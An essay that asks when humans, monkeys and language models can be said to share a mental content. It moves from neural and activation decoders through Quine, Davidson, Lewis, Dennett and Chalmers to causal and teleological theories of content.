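# When do different kinds of minds share the same mental content?

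## What it means to say that two minds share a thought

Mental content is what a mental state is about. Two people who believe that it is raining have beliefs with the same content, even if they speak different languages. Sharing content seems ordinary between people who can talk to each other, but philosophers have long disputed whether it extends to creatures that cannot talk. The dispute now has a practical side, because researchers can turn brain recordings and the internal states of artificial neural networks into English sentences.

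Suppose a woman in a scanner watches a film of a leopard walking towards the camera. A monkey with electrodes in its visual cortex looks at a photograph of a leopard. A language model, a program that continues text, processes a story in which a leopard has crept up to a camp. Researchers have attached a decoder to each. A decoder is a procedure that takes signals from a system and returns a description of what those signals are about. All three decoders print "a leopard is near".

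The case is invented, but each part of it resembles real laboratory work. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) generated descriptive sentences from the brain activity of six people as they watched or recalled short videos. In *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi (2026) identified which photograph a macaque was looking at from electrical activity in its visual cortex. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, built a tool that produces English text from a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

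Someone looking at the three identical printouts might draw any of four conclusions:

- **Information:** the signal carries information about leopards, in the sense that it varies with whether a leopard is there.
- **Representation:** the system itself represents a leopard as being near.
- **Belief:** the system believes that a leopard is near.
- **Sameness:** the three beliefs have the same content.

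Each of these requires more than the one above it. People can easily move down the list without noticing, partly because a decoder prints a whole English sentence, which looks like something somebody believes.

### Content, vehicle and attitude

The content of the belief that a leopard is near is that a leopard is near, which is either true or false. The belief also has a vehicle, which Egan describes in *How to think about mental content* as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. In the woman and the monkey, the vehicle would be some pattern of firing neurons, and in the language model it would be a vector of activations. The same sentence can be written in ink or in chalk, and it is an open question whether vehicles as physically different as these can similarly have the same content.

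*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) points out that theorists use the word "vehicle" exactly when they want to leave open which content a state carries, or whether it carries any. Researchers running a decoding experiment start from this position. They have signals from candidate vehicles and want to find out what content those vehicles carry.

A thinker also takes an attitude, or stance, towards a content. A wildlife photographer may hope that a leopard is near while a goatherd fears it, and both may come to believe that one is. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, follows common usage in calling such states propositional attitudes, since each is directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. The comparison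 is apt because a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, while a desire that doesn't match it is only unsatisfied.

Chalmers warns that activity corresponding to the concepts *kill* and *humans* is equally consistent with a system that represents "Kill humans" and one that represents "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a decoder that detected only *leopard* and *near* would respond even to someone who had just been relieved to learn that no leopard was near.

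### Training and scoring a decoder

Most decoders learn from labelled examples, which is called supervised decoding. The experimenter shows a monkey thousands of pictures, records the signal that follows each one, and pairs each recording with a label for the picture. A program then looks for a rule that predicts the labels from the recordings. In a linear decoder, the simplest kind, the rule is a set of weights, one for each recording channel. The decoder multiplies each channel's activity by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs "leopard" if the total passes a threshold. The experimenter then tests the rule on recordings that weren't used to fit it.

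A probe is a small decoder for the activations of an artificial neural network. Chalmers describes probes that Belinda Li and colleagues trained in 2021 on a network that had processed short texts about a miniature world. One text put a key in a chest. The probes could recover, from the activations alone, whether the proposition that the chest contains the key was true in that world. Chalmers notes that the method depends on knowing the right answers in advance. Those answers are easy to get for a picture or a toy story, but much harder to get for a belief that nobody has voiced.

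A decoder's score means little unless we know how well guessing would do. Suppose the test consists of 100 recordings, 50 with a leopard on the screen and 50 without. Guessing gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, so a decoder that gets 80 right is far above chance. But if only 10 of the 100 recordings involve a leopard, a device that prints "no leopard" every time gets 90 right without using the signal.

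Information theory offers a measure that avoids this trap. Write *s* for the feature of interest (leopard or no leopard) and *r* for the neural response. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use the standard definition of the mutual information between them,

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r),

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature beforehand and H(s | r) is the average uncertainty that remains once the response is known. Dividing by H(s) gives a number from 0 to 1, which they call the sensitivity of the response to the feature. In the balanced test H(s) is exactly one bit. If the decoder's mistakes fall evenly on both kinds of trial, an answer that is right 80% of the time leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies 0.28 of the bit, and the signal behind it must carry at least that much. The device that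 always prints "no leopard" supplies nothing, for all its 90%.

Experiments often use a harder test than a yes-or-no choice. Ciferri and colleagues trained a decoder on recordings from two macaques that had viewed more than 20,000 photographs, keeping 100 photographs out of the training. The decoder then had to pick which of those 100 a macaque had seen. Its first choice was correct 69.3% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Horikawa's method identified the video a person was watching in about half of cases, also from 100 candidates. The higher score for macaques doesn't show that their minds are easier to decode, because they had electrodes in the brain and looked at still photographs, while the people lay in a scanner and watched films.

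Turning a brain signal into a sentence takes additional steps. Horikawa trained linear decoders to use brain activity to predict the numbers that a language model computes from human-written captions of the videos. A second program then started with a meaningless placeholder and replaced and inserted words over 100 rounds, keeping the candidates whose numbers were closest to those decoded from the brain.

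Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no labels for what an activation is about, so they tested whether their tool's descriptions contain enough information to rebuild the activations. One network turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is the share of variation among activations that the rebuilt versions capture. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect copies would score 1. They reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions tend to get the theme right and the details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a particular king who never appears in it. Similarly, a printout about a leopard could come from a story about a lion. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough to identify an activation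 and still misdescribe what the activation does.

Even a plain accuracy score depends on the alternatives that the experimenter included. Vervet monkeys, small African monkeys, give different alarm calls for different predators. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) used a statistical classifier to sort 235 calls from 24 females by whether a leopard (or similar ground predator), an eagle or a snake had prompted them. It sorted 98.7% correctly. When they added similar-sounding calls from fights within and between groups, accuracy fell to 71.4%. The classifier still identified 94.5% of the calls at ground predators, and mostly confused the other calls with one another. The first figure alone would suggest that the whole repertoire is a reliable code for predators.

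### From information to a shared belief

To support the information claim, a decoder only has to score well above chance on a fair test. Even so, the claim can be wrong about which feature the signal tracks. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain registers the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose ripe apples tend to be red. A response to redness would then look like a response to ripeness. Similarly, if most of the leopards in the training pictures stand in yellow grass, the decoder may be detecting the grass instead of the leopards.

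Information in a system counts as a representation only if the system itself uses it. Martínez gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. A botanist can count the rings, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree. Representations can also be wrong. A monkey that bolts up a tree when it sees a dappled log has misrepresented the log as a leopard, whereas a mere correlation between a signal and leopards can be weak but not mistaken.

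Chalmers sorts the main ideas about what fixes content in a similar way. Some appeal to the information that a state carries, others to how the system uses it, and theories increasingly appeal to both. Vervet behaviour provides some evidence of use. *Preliminary evidence for one-trial social learning of vervet monkey alarm calling* cites the classic observation that these monkeys climb trees when they hear the call for a ground predator and stand upright to scan the ground when they hear the call for a snake. Yet Martínez reports that cognitive scientists still disagree over whether the calls are representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* lists Daniel Dennett and Stephen Stich among the philosophers who deny that there are mental representations at all.

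The woman in the scanner best illustrates why believing something takes more than representing it. Her brain represents a leopard coming closer, but she does not believe that a leopard is near, because she knows she is watching a film. Horikawa's decoders, trained on people watching videos, also worked when the same people recalled the videos while looking at nothing in particular. Since the same output can come from seeing or remembering, it shows the content of a mental state but not the person's attitude toward that content.

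It is hard to know whether a photograph flashed for a fifth of a second gives the monkey any belief about its surroundings. The language model's activations might track what is true in the story, what a character believes, or merely which words are likely to come next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model's underlying beliefs cannot be observed and test for them indirectly, by checking whether the descriptions change when the input changes in relevant ways. Šekrst and Geld reply that a belief, a representation of the task instructions and a disposition towards a certain output could all pass such tests.

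Chalmers proposes a broader notion of attitude, on which even a system without a mind, such as a thermostat, can have a model of the world in place of beliefs and goals in place of desires. Readers who doubt that a language model can believe anything can use this weaker notion and still ask whether two systems share the same content.

The three printouts match partly because all the decoders print English, so the match alone doesn't show that the states behind them have the same content. The monkey's state may be about leopards. It may instead be about big ground predators in general, since vervets give the same "chirp" to leopards, lions and cheetahs, or it may be closer to an instruction to climb. Price and colleagues note that the early experiments left it unclear whether an eagle call referred to a kind of raptor, an escape strategy or both. Ciferri and colleagues observe that the distinction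 between a desk and a bed belongs to human culture, and that telling the two apart from their macaques' neurons is no evidence that the monkeys draw the distinction as a person would.

### Standards of sameness

Whether the woman, the monkey and the model share a content also depends on what "same" means, and there are several candidates.

The most lenient standard is sameness of reference. Two thoughts match if they are about the same things and attribute the same properties to them. By this standard, a zoologist and a toddler who both think a leopard is near share a thought, however little else they have in common. But reference can depend on a thinker's surroundings. Chalmers cites Hilary Putnam's thought experiment of a Twin Earth, where the stuff in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemistry. An inhabitant's word "water" refers to that stuff, although everything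 in her head may match her double on Earth. This standard is hard to apply to a language model whose training data covers leopards only in text.

A stricter standard also requires that both minds think of the thing in the same way. The argument for it goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. Hesperus (the evening star) and Phosphorus (the morning star) are both the planet Venus. Someone who has not learned this can rationally believe that Hesperus is a planet and doubt that Phosphorus is. If content were reference alone, she would believe and doubt the same thing. By this standard, a monkey that knows leopards as a shape in the grass and a woman who knows them from zoos and books could have the same animal in mind and still think different thoughts.

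Another standard is whether the thought plays the same role in each mind's reasoning. From "a leopard is near" the woman can conclude that a mammal is near, that the animal is not a cheetah, and that the camp needs a fence. The monkey calls and climbs. The model can write out most of the woman's conclusions but cannot climb. No two people draw exactly the same conclusions from a thought, so defenders of this standard have to specify which inferences count. Otherwise, even neighbours would share hardly any thoughts.

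The remaining option is to treat sharing as a matter of degree and ask how similarly two systems group things, for instance whether both place leopards closer to lions than to logs. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons in the macaque visual cortex in this way with the numerical codes that artificial networks assign to images and text, and found partial alignment. We would expect partial alignment if sharing comes in degrees, but the result leaves open how much alignment is enough to count as sharing a thought, and across which items.

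These standards can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The woman and the monkey might share a thought if the standard is reference but not if it is role in reasoning, so a report that a brain and a machine have "the same concept" is incomplete unless it specifies the standard.

A decoder that learned its vocabulary from human descriptions will describe whatever it detects in a monkey or a language model in human terms. If using it on humans, monkeys and language models already assumes that they share the contents those terms describe, then matching outputs are not evidence that they do.

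Philosophers hold four main kinds of view about shared content. Interpretationists hold that two minds share a content when the best overall interpretation of each mind assigns it that content, where the best interpretation makes the creature largely rational and its beliefs largely true. Defenders of causal and functional theories hold that two states share a content when the same sort of thing in the world causes them and they have the same function in their systems. Structuralists hold that two states share a content when they occupy matching places in their systems' patterns of similarity and difference. Sceptics hold that minds of different kinds never share exactly the same content, and that using one label for both, such as "a leopard is near", is at best a useful approximation.

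## Shared content as what the best interpretation assigns

Interpretationists start from how people ordinarily work out what someone believes. Suppose a woman on safari hears a growl, backs away and shuts herself in her car. Her companions will conclude that she wants to stay alive and thinks a leopard is near. According to interpretationism, having a belief is nothing more than fitting into an interpretation of this kind.

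Byrne's *Interpretivism* formulates the view as the claim that a creature believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would attribute that belief to it, and that we can know this equivalence without doing experiments. The ideal interpreter is a human with unlimited concentration and no errors of perception. She starts with no knowledge of the creature's beliefs, since otherwise the equivalence would be trivial. Byrne finds the view in the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote that "all there is to really and truly believing that p" is for the belief to occur in the most predictive interpretation of a system.

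The view suits comparisons between different kinds of minds because it doesn't require their vehicles to resemble each other. It also explains why two physically identical creatures in identical surroundings could not differ in what they believe, because an interpreter would have no reason to treat them differently. But Byrne points out that the interpreter needs beliefs of her own, so the equivalence cannot explain belief in terms of something more basic.

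### Quine's rabbit

Davidson started from his teacher W. V. Quine's question of how much a translator could learn about a completely unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the argument. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would say. To test her guess she needs the local words for yes and no, which she has taken to be "Evet" and "York". She points to a rabbit of a different colour and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker answers "Evet". When she asks again with an owl in view, he answers "York".

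After many such trials she knows which stimulations prompt the speaker to accept "Gavagai" and which prompt him to reject it. Quine called these two sets of stimulations together the stimulus meaning of the sentence, and it is the same as the stimulus meaning of "Lo, a rabbit".

Another translator could write "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" instead, since whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an attached part of it, such as an ear or a foot. A third could write "Lo, a rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life. All these translations predict the speaker's "yes" and "no" answers equally well, although rabbits, their parts and their stages are different things.

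The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and foot are different parts, so the answer "Evet" ("yes") seems to show that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits. Quine replied that the translator has also had to translate the local words for "is the same as". If those words mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the answer also fits rabbit parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the test, while Christopher Hookway defended Quine's view that a translator can always accommodate the result by adjusting the rest of her dictionary.

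Quine thought that the only facts about meaning are facts about how people are disposed to speak, and that these facts don't favour one translation over the others. On this view, there is no single right translation, rather than one that is merely hard to find. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he held that whether two expressions are alike in meaning has no determinate answer beyond what people's speech dispositions settle.

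Noam Chomsky objected that evidence always leaves room for more than one theory. Physicists do not conclude from this that there are no facts about physics, so linguists need not conclude that about translation. Quine answered that translation has an extra problem, because rival translations would still fit all the physical facts even after we had settled on one theory of nature. His answer depends on his assumption that behaviour supplies all the relevant facts. Other critics object that the argument also applies to a speaker's own words, and that people surely know whether they mean rabbits or rabbit parts.

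Quine's problem differs from the ordinary uncertainty about vervet alarm calls. A researcher who wonders whether a call is about leopards or about big ground predators in general can test this by showing the monkeys a lion. But she could not show them any animal that would settle whether the call is about leopards or about undetached leopard parts.

### Davidson and charity

Davidson wanted a theory that gives the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences is true, for example that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. In his account, an interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. A speaker who says "Es regnet" on rainy days may mean that it is raining and believe that it is, or she may mean that the sun is shining and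 wrongly believe that it is. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs at the same time.

The interpreter can only begin by making an assumption about one of them, and the principle of charity provides it. According to Rawling, the principle requires her to treat the speaker both as largely rational and as having largely true beliefs, at least about the speaker's immediate surroundings. The interpreter therefore assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain. She then checks her reading against other sentences that use the same words. This lets her rule out the theory that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Both sentences are true, but the speaker uses "Schnee" around snow and not around grass.

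A charitable interpretation can attribute mistakes to the speaker. If she says "Es regnet" when a garden sprinkler is wetting the window, the most intelligible reading is that she falsely believes that it is raining.

Davidson regarded charity as a condition of understanding anyone, not as a hypothesis that observation could confirm or refute. Suppose an interpreter tried to find out whether a speaker's beliefs are mostly true without assuming charity. To discover that a belief is false, she would first have to know what it is about, and she can learn that only by comparing the sentences the speaker holds true with the speaker's surroundings. If she can't assume that the two generally fit, the sentences could mean anything, and no observation would favor one reading over another. So evidence that nearly all of the speaker's beliefs are false would undermine the interpretation it came from.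 Charity therefore differs from a statistical prior in machine translation, which enough data can outweigh.

Any creature we can interpret will therefore agree with us about a great deal. Davidson did not extend this to animals without language, because he thought they had no thoughts to interpret.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argued against Davidson that if interpretation were inherently charitable, the traditional worry that our beliefs about the external world might be false would never arise. McGinn thinks it absurd to dispose of the worry that way. Davidson's argument does seem to show that an interpreter who starts from nothing needs charity, but a creature with mostly false beliefs might be one that nobody could interpret. Ruling out such a creature requires assuming that beliefs are only what an interpreter could find, which is what interpretationists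 were trying to establish.

### Lewis and the facts about Karl

David Lewis (1974) allowed his interpreter far more evidence. In *Radical Interpretation*, he imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the state of every particle in his brain, his history, and how he would behave in other circumstances. The interpreter must "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the mental facts, not how anyone could discover the mental facts. For this reason Byrne does not count him as an interpretationist in the strict sense, but his account also makes content depend on the interpretation that best satisfies certain constraints.

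Lewis listed six constraints. His version of charity requires that Karl believe roughly what we would believe if we had had his evidence and training, including the errors we would have made. His rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In decision theory terms, Karl's action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him.

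A small example shows why an interpreter needs both principles. Suppose a monkey feeding on the ground gives probability *p* to there being a leopard near. If there is one, staying on the ground will cost the monkey *L*. Climbing a tree avoids the danger but costs *c* in lost food. The expected cost of staying is *pL*, so a rational monkey climbs when

pL > c.

A monkey with *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 90 and a monkey with *p* = 0.9 and *L* = 10 will both climb whenever the food is worth less than 9. The first is terrified of leopards but doubts that any are around, while the second is almost sure there is a leopard but isn't very worried. Changing the amount of food won't tell them apart, because their choices depend only on the product of *p* and *L*. Charity can help, because the interpreter should assign a high *p* to a monkey that has just had a clear view of a leopard.

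Lewis preferred to work out beliefs and desires first, from all kinds of behaviour, and then interpret words. On this approach, a creature can have beliefs without having a language.

He required much more for words, and his own example was an alarm word. For "Ionlay!" to mean that a lion is present, Karl must want not to say it unless a lion is present, and must believe that a lion is present when he hears it. He must also believe that his partners have the same desire and respond in the same way, and that they expect the same of him. When a vervet climbs a tree on hearing a call, we have some evidence that it believes a predator is near, but much less evidence about what it expects other monkeys to expect. So a woman and a vervet could share a belief about a predator even if the vervet's call lacks the kind of meaning a word has.

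Lewis also had to decide how much of a thinker's environment should count in interpreting them. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he discusses Pierre, who has heard that a city named Londres is pretty. The city is London, but if Pierre had heard of Bristol under that name, everything in his head could have been the same. Lewis wanted the interpretation to record only what is in the head, so two people can share a content while their thoughts refer to different cities.

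In the postscripts, Lewis also changed his account so that Karl's states have the contents that the best scheme for his whole kind assigns to them, which matters for unusual minds. He compared this to a model of calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a number in register 17. In a defective calculator that state might not do its usual job, but we would still say that it stores the number, because that is what it does in calculators of that model. Lewis admitted that it may be unclear which kind is relevant, and that content is indeterminate if different choices give different answers. For a language model, the kind might be one trained network, a family of networks or language models in general.

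### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's requirements were weaker than Lewis's. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its moves from its physics or its design, but both are far too complicated. She does better by treating it as an opponent that wants to win and chooses moves to that end, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts what it will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Dennett regarded the patterns in behaviour that make the strategy work as real, even though an observer sees them only by taking the stance. Two interpretations can describe the same pattern and predict it equally well. Dennett called this a "tie for first" and thought there need not be any further fact that settles which interpretation is correct.

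On this account, a belief does not need a separate vehicle inside the system, which many people find hard to accept. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a brainless human body controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer has an enormous list of what a typical person would do after any history and stimulus. An interpreter watching the body would attribute ordinary beliefs to it, but Peacocke thinks it has none. Byrne finds that verdict debatable, and adds that an interpretationist could accept it by telling the ideal interpreter about the relevant inner facts, which Lewis's interpreter would already know.

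### Interpretations as temperature scales

Davidson thought that a person could have definite beliefs even if several interpretations fit her equally well. He compared interpretations to temperature scales. An afternoon that is 20 degrees Celsius is also 68 degrees Fahrenheit. We don't conclude that these numbers conflict or that temperature is unreal, because we know how to convert one into the other.

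To show that words work in a similar way, Davidson described two theories of "Rome is a city in Italy". In the usual theory, "Rome" refers to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to cities in Italy. In the other, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The sentence is true in both theories or false in both. An interpreter can use either one, as long as she doesn't switch halfway through.

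This makes judgements of sameness relative to a scheme. Two thermometers that both read 40 agree only if they use the same scale, and a reading of 40 Celsius agrees with one of 104 Fahrenheit. Likewise, if the same English sentence appears in the interpretations of a woman and a monkey, that is little evidence that they share a content unless the interpreters used the sentence in the same way. Two different sentences might also record the same content.

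The comparison works less well for another of Davidson's examples. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". If we take her to mean green by the word, she shares our belief that emeralds are green. If we take her to mean blue, she has a false belief about emeralds. Davidson held that either interpretation is acceptable if we stick to it. But she shares our belief under only one of them, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes two equally warm rooms differ in temperature. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) separates indeterminacy about reference from indeterminacy about truth, and asks whether each has a counterpart in measurement. The emerald example involves indeterminacy about truth, and it is a problem for anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer to whether two people share a belief.

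Davidson could answer that both interpretations describe one stable pattern in what she says and does, and differ only in how they divide it between meaning and belief. He therefore thought there are facts about meaning that we can capture in more than one way, whereas Quine thought there are no such facts.

### From Karl to a computer

Chalmers extends the programme to artificial systems. While Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour and Lewis's from physical facts, Chalmers proposes starting from computational facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis only imagined having complete knowledge of Karl, but researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm an AI system is running. Chalmers notes, however, that no general procedure can work out everything an algorithm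 will eventually do.

Chalmers's goal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's propositional attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. He takes a format for the entries from Lewis, in which each entry specifies an attitude, its degree, the time, and a sentence that expresses the content in a given context. An entry for a monkey might record that at noon it believed, to degree 0.9, what "a leopard is near" expresses in English.

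A full log could be infinite, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes. He also hopes for logs that record a system's reasons for its attitudes and the mechanisms behind them.

Even if an artificial system's psychology is very unlike ours, Chalmers expects that it will, like us, tend to do what it believes will bring about what it desires, because this is part of what believing and desiring are. He suggests that if a language model's answer to a question changes with the wording, the model may have no settled belief on the matter. People can also be in this state, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing.

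Chalmers allows for contents that no sentence of our language expresses. A mouse's map-like representation of places, for example, may be accurate or inaccurate without corresponding to any sentence, and he thinks a log might need new notation for such cases. This seems to conflict with Davidson's view. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he argued that we can make no good sense of the idea that different people or cultures conceptualise the world in different ways, which he took to mean having languages that cannot be translated into each other. The conflict is smaller if the new notation works, because it would extend our language to express these contents. A content that no extension of our language could express would be a harder case. Davidson would doubt that it was a thought at all, while Chalmers could say that our log was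 incomplete.

### Whether the log has a right answer

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, uses Quine's problem to challenge thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no unique series of thoughts for a log to record. The log's contents would then depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to single out one interpretation.

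Lewis conceded that settling the truth conditions of sentences can leave the reference of individual words open, as in Quine's example. He also accepted that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several may be equally good compromises. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still assign different beliefs. A proof that they could, he wrote, would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

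Lewis later proposed a further constraint on interpretation, that other things being equal, words refer to natural groupings of things rather than contrived ones. "Green" therefore refers to green things, and not to things that are green up to some date and blue afterwards, even if a speaker's use so far fits both. By the same reasoning, "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Hilary Putnam had argued that any extra constraint is only more words, which themselves need interpreting. Lewis replied that naturalness is a feature of the world, not another sentence in the theory. His view requires accepting, without further explanation, that some groupings are natural and others are not.

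Others would look inside the system, because two interpretations that predict the same behaviour may fit its internal workings differently. Quine's argument relied on behaviour being the only evidence. If a network kept separate records of a rabbit's parts and combined them only later, that would affect how to interpret it. But internal evidence can't settle everything, because an activation that occurs whenever a rabbit is in view also occurs whenever an undetached rabbit part is. Chalmers himself says that theories which fix content by use often leave content indeterminate in many ways.

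We can also accept some indeterminacy. Lewis suggests in his postscripts that when several interpretations tie, we can credit Karl with only the attitudes on which they agree. A thought log could likewise print only the entries that appear in every one of the best interpretations. Such a log would be shorter, but it would not depend on an arbitrary choice among them. This seems the best reply to the 2026 objection, provided that the interpretations agree on enough to be useful. They might not agree on much for a system very unlike us, and nobody has yet built a log to test this.

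### What the leopard decoder has found

For an interpretationist, none of the three systems believes that a leopard is near, even though all three decoders printed "a leopard is near." A printout is one piece of evidence about a whole system, and the best interpretation has to fit the rest of the evidence too. The woman in the scanner lies still and knows that she is watching a film, so the best interpretation does not assign her the belief. There is also little reason to assign it to a laboratory monkey that has seen thousands of harmless photographs and sits calmly through another. A language model acts mainly by producing text. If it continues the story with frightened campers but would tell a user that she is in no danger, the best interpretation is that it believes a leopard is near the camp in the story.

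The verdict changes if the woman and a wild vervet both see a real leopard. Both give the alarm and get out of reach, and both have reason to want to. But the vervet gives the same call for a lion. If the call expressed the belief that a leopard is near, the vervet would be mistaken every time it saw a lion, so the more charitable interpretation is that it believes a big ground predator is near. The woman believes that too, so they share this belief. A decoder that printed "a leopard is near" for both would be right about the woman but too specific about the vervet, even if it never printed this when the predator was a lion.

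## Shared content as sameness of cause and function

An interpretationist decides what a vervet's alarm is about by asking which reading makes the monkey most reasonable. Causal and functional theorists think the alarm had its content before anyone interpreted it. They explain that content by what triggers the alarm, what the alarm leads to, and how the animal came to have it. On these views, two very different minds share a content if their states stand in the right relation to the same sort of thing.

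On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* shows why this fails. A woman glimpses a piece of crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Paper has caused her *cat* state, so on this theory the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and she has made no mistake. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. It also arises when nobody is mistaken. If a friend's talk of his childhood dog reminds a man of his own childhood cat, talk of dogs has caused a *cat* state that isn't about talk of dogs.

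### Which causes count

The main theories each add a condition meant to exclude the crumpled paper. If S is a state of a creature and X is a feature of the world, they run roughly as follows:

- Fred Dretske: S represents X if S has the function of indicating X.
- Jerry Fodor: S represents X if Xs cause S, and other things cause S only because Xs do.
- Ruth Millikan: S represents X if the systems that use S needed it to go with X in order to do what selection favoured them for.
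- Karen Neander: S represents X if the system that produces S has the function of producing it in response to X.
- Nicholas Shea: S represents X if S carries information about X that helps explain how the system performs a task which selection or learning has stabilised.

"Function" here has a biological sense. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection kept hearts, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart still has that function even when it can't pump. In the same way, a mental state can have the function of occurring with X and still occur without X, which makes mistakes possible.

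Dretske needed functions because his notion of indication is so strict. S indicates X only if, under the right background conditions,

P(X | S) = 1.

In a neighbourhood where doorbells ring only when a visitor presses them, the ringing indicates a visitor. If squirrels start ringing the doorbells because people now make them out of nuts, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor. Indication can never be wrong, because a state indicates X only if it doesn't occur without X. But a state that learning or evolution recruited to indicate X can later occur without X, and so be wrong. Fodor doubted that real states meet this strict condition even while they are being recruited.

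Millikan requires only that S accompanied X often enough for the creature's ancestors to benefit. A monkey that bolts at twenty rustles and escapes one leopard may do better than a monkey that ignores every rustle, so its alarm can be about predators even though it is wrong nineteen times in twenty.

### The frog

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past its eyes, and in its pond most such things are flies. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses experimenters' reports that frogs also snap at cardboard cut-outs with only the general shape and movement of worms. A frog that snaps at cardboard has made a mistake if the state behind the snap means *food*, but not if it means *small dark moving thing*.

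On Millikan's theory, the frog's state means *food*. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, and that explains why frogs still have a prey-catching system. *Fly* is too narrow, since other insects would have fed them just as well. Critics point out that the ancestors also needed oxygen and gravity, which the state surely isn't about. Millikan can reply that content includes only conditions that vary with the state. But critics also worry that the content will expand to *food that is not infected, with no crow about*, since an infected fly or a nearby crow could keep snapping from helping the frog.

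Fodor's condition favours the moving dot as the content of the frog's state. Flies set off the state only because they are small, dark and moving, and cardboard would still set it off if there were no flies. Neander reaches a similar answer from the science of vision. A visual system can detect that something is nutritious only by first detecting how it looks, so she argues that a theory on which the frog represents only *food* gives perceptual scientists the wrong content.

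Dretske found that the first version of his theory couldn't settle a similar case. Some ocean bacteria carry tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, and their history fits both. He then suggested that a creature has determinate content only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of ways is eventually complete. For the frog, Shea's condition seems to favour *food*, because the link with food directly explains why snapping feeds the frog, while the link with dots explains it only because most dots are edible.

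Everyone expects the frog to snap at the cardboard. The dispute is about whether the snap is an error, so more tests with cardboard won't settle it. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan wrote that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out the fine-grained content that people assume mental representations have.

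One compromise is that Millikan explains why frogs have the state and Neander explains how their vision works, so each may use the content that suits her purpose. There is then no single answer to what content the frog's state has, or to who shares it.

A toad shares the frog's content on Millikan's theory, because snapping fed the ancestors of both, but it may not on Neander's. In Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments, toads hunted a strip of card that moved lengthwise, like a worm, and largely ignored the same strip when it moved broadside on. The toad's state might therefore be about long things moving lengthwise.

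A person watching the fly may share the content *small dark moving thing* with the frog at an early stage of vision. Her belief that a fly is there has a different history, which includes biology lessons and hearing other people talk about flies.

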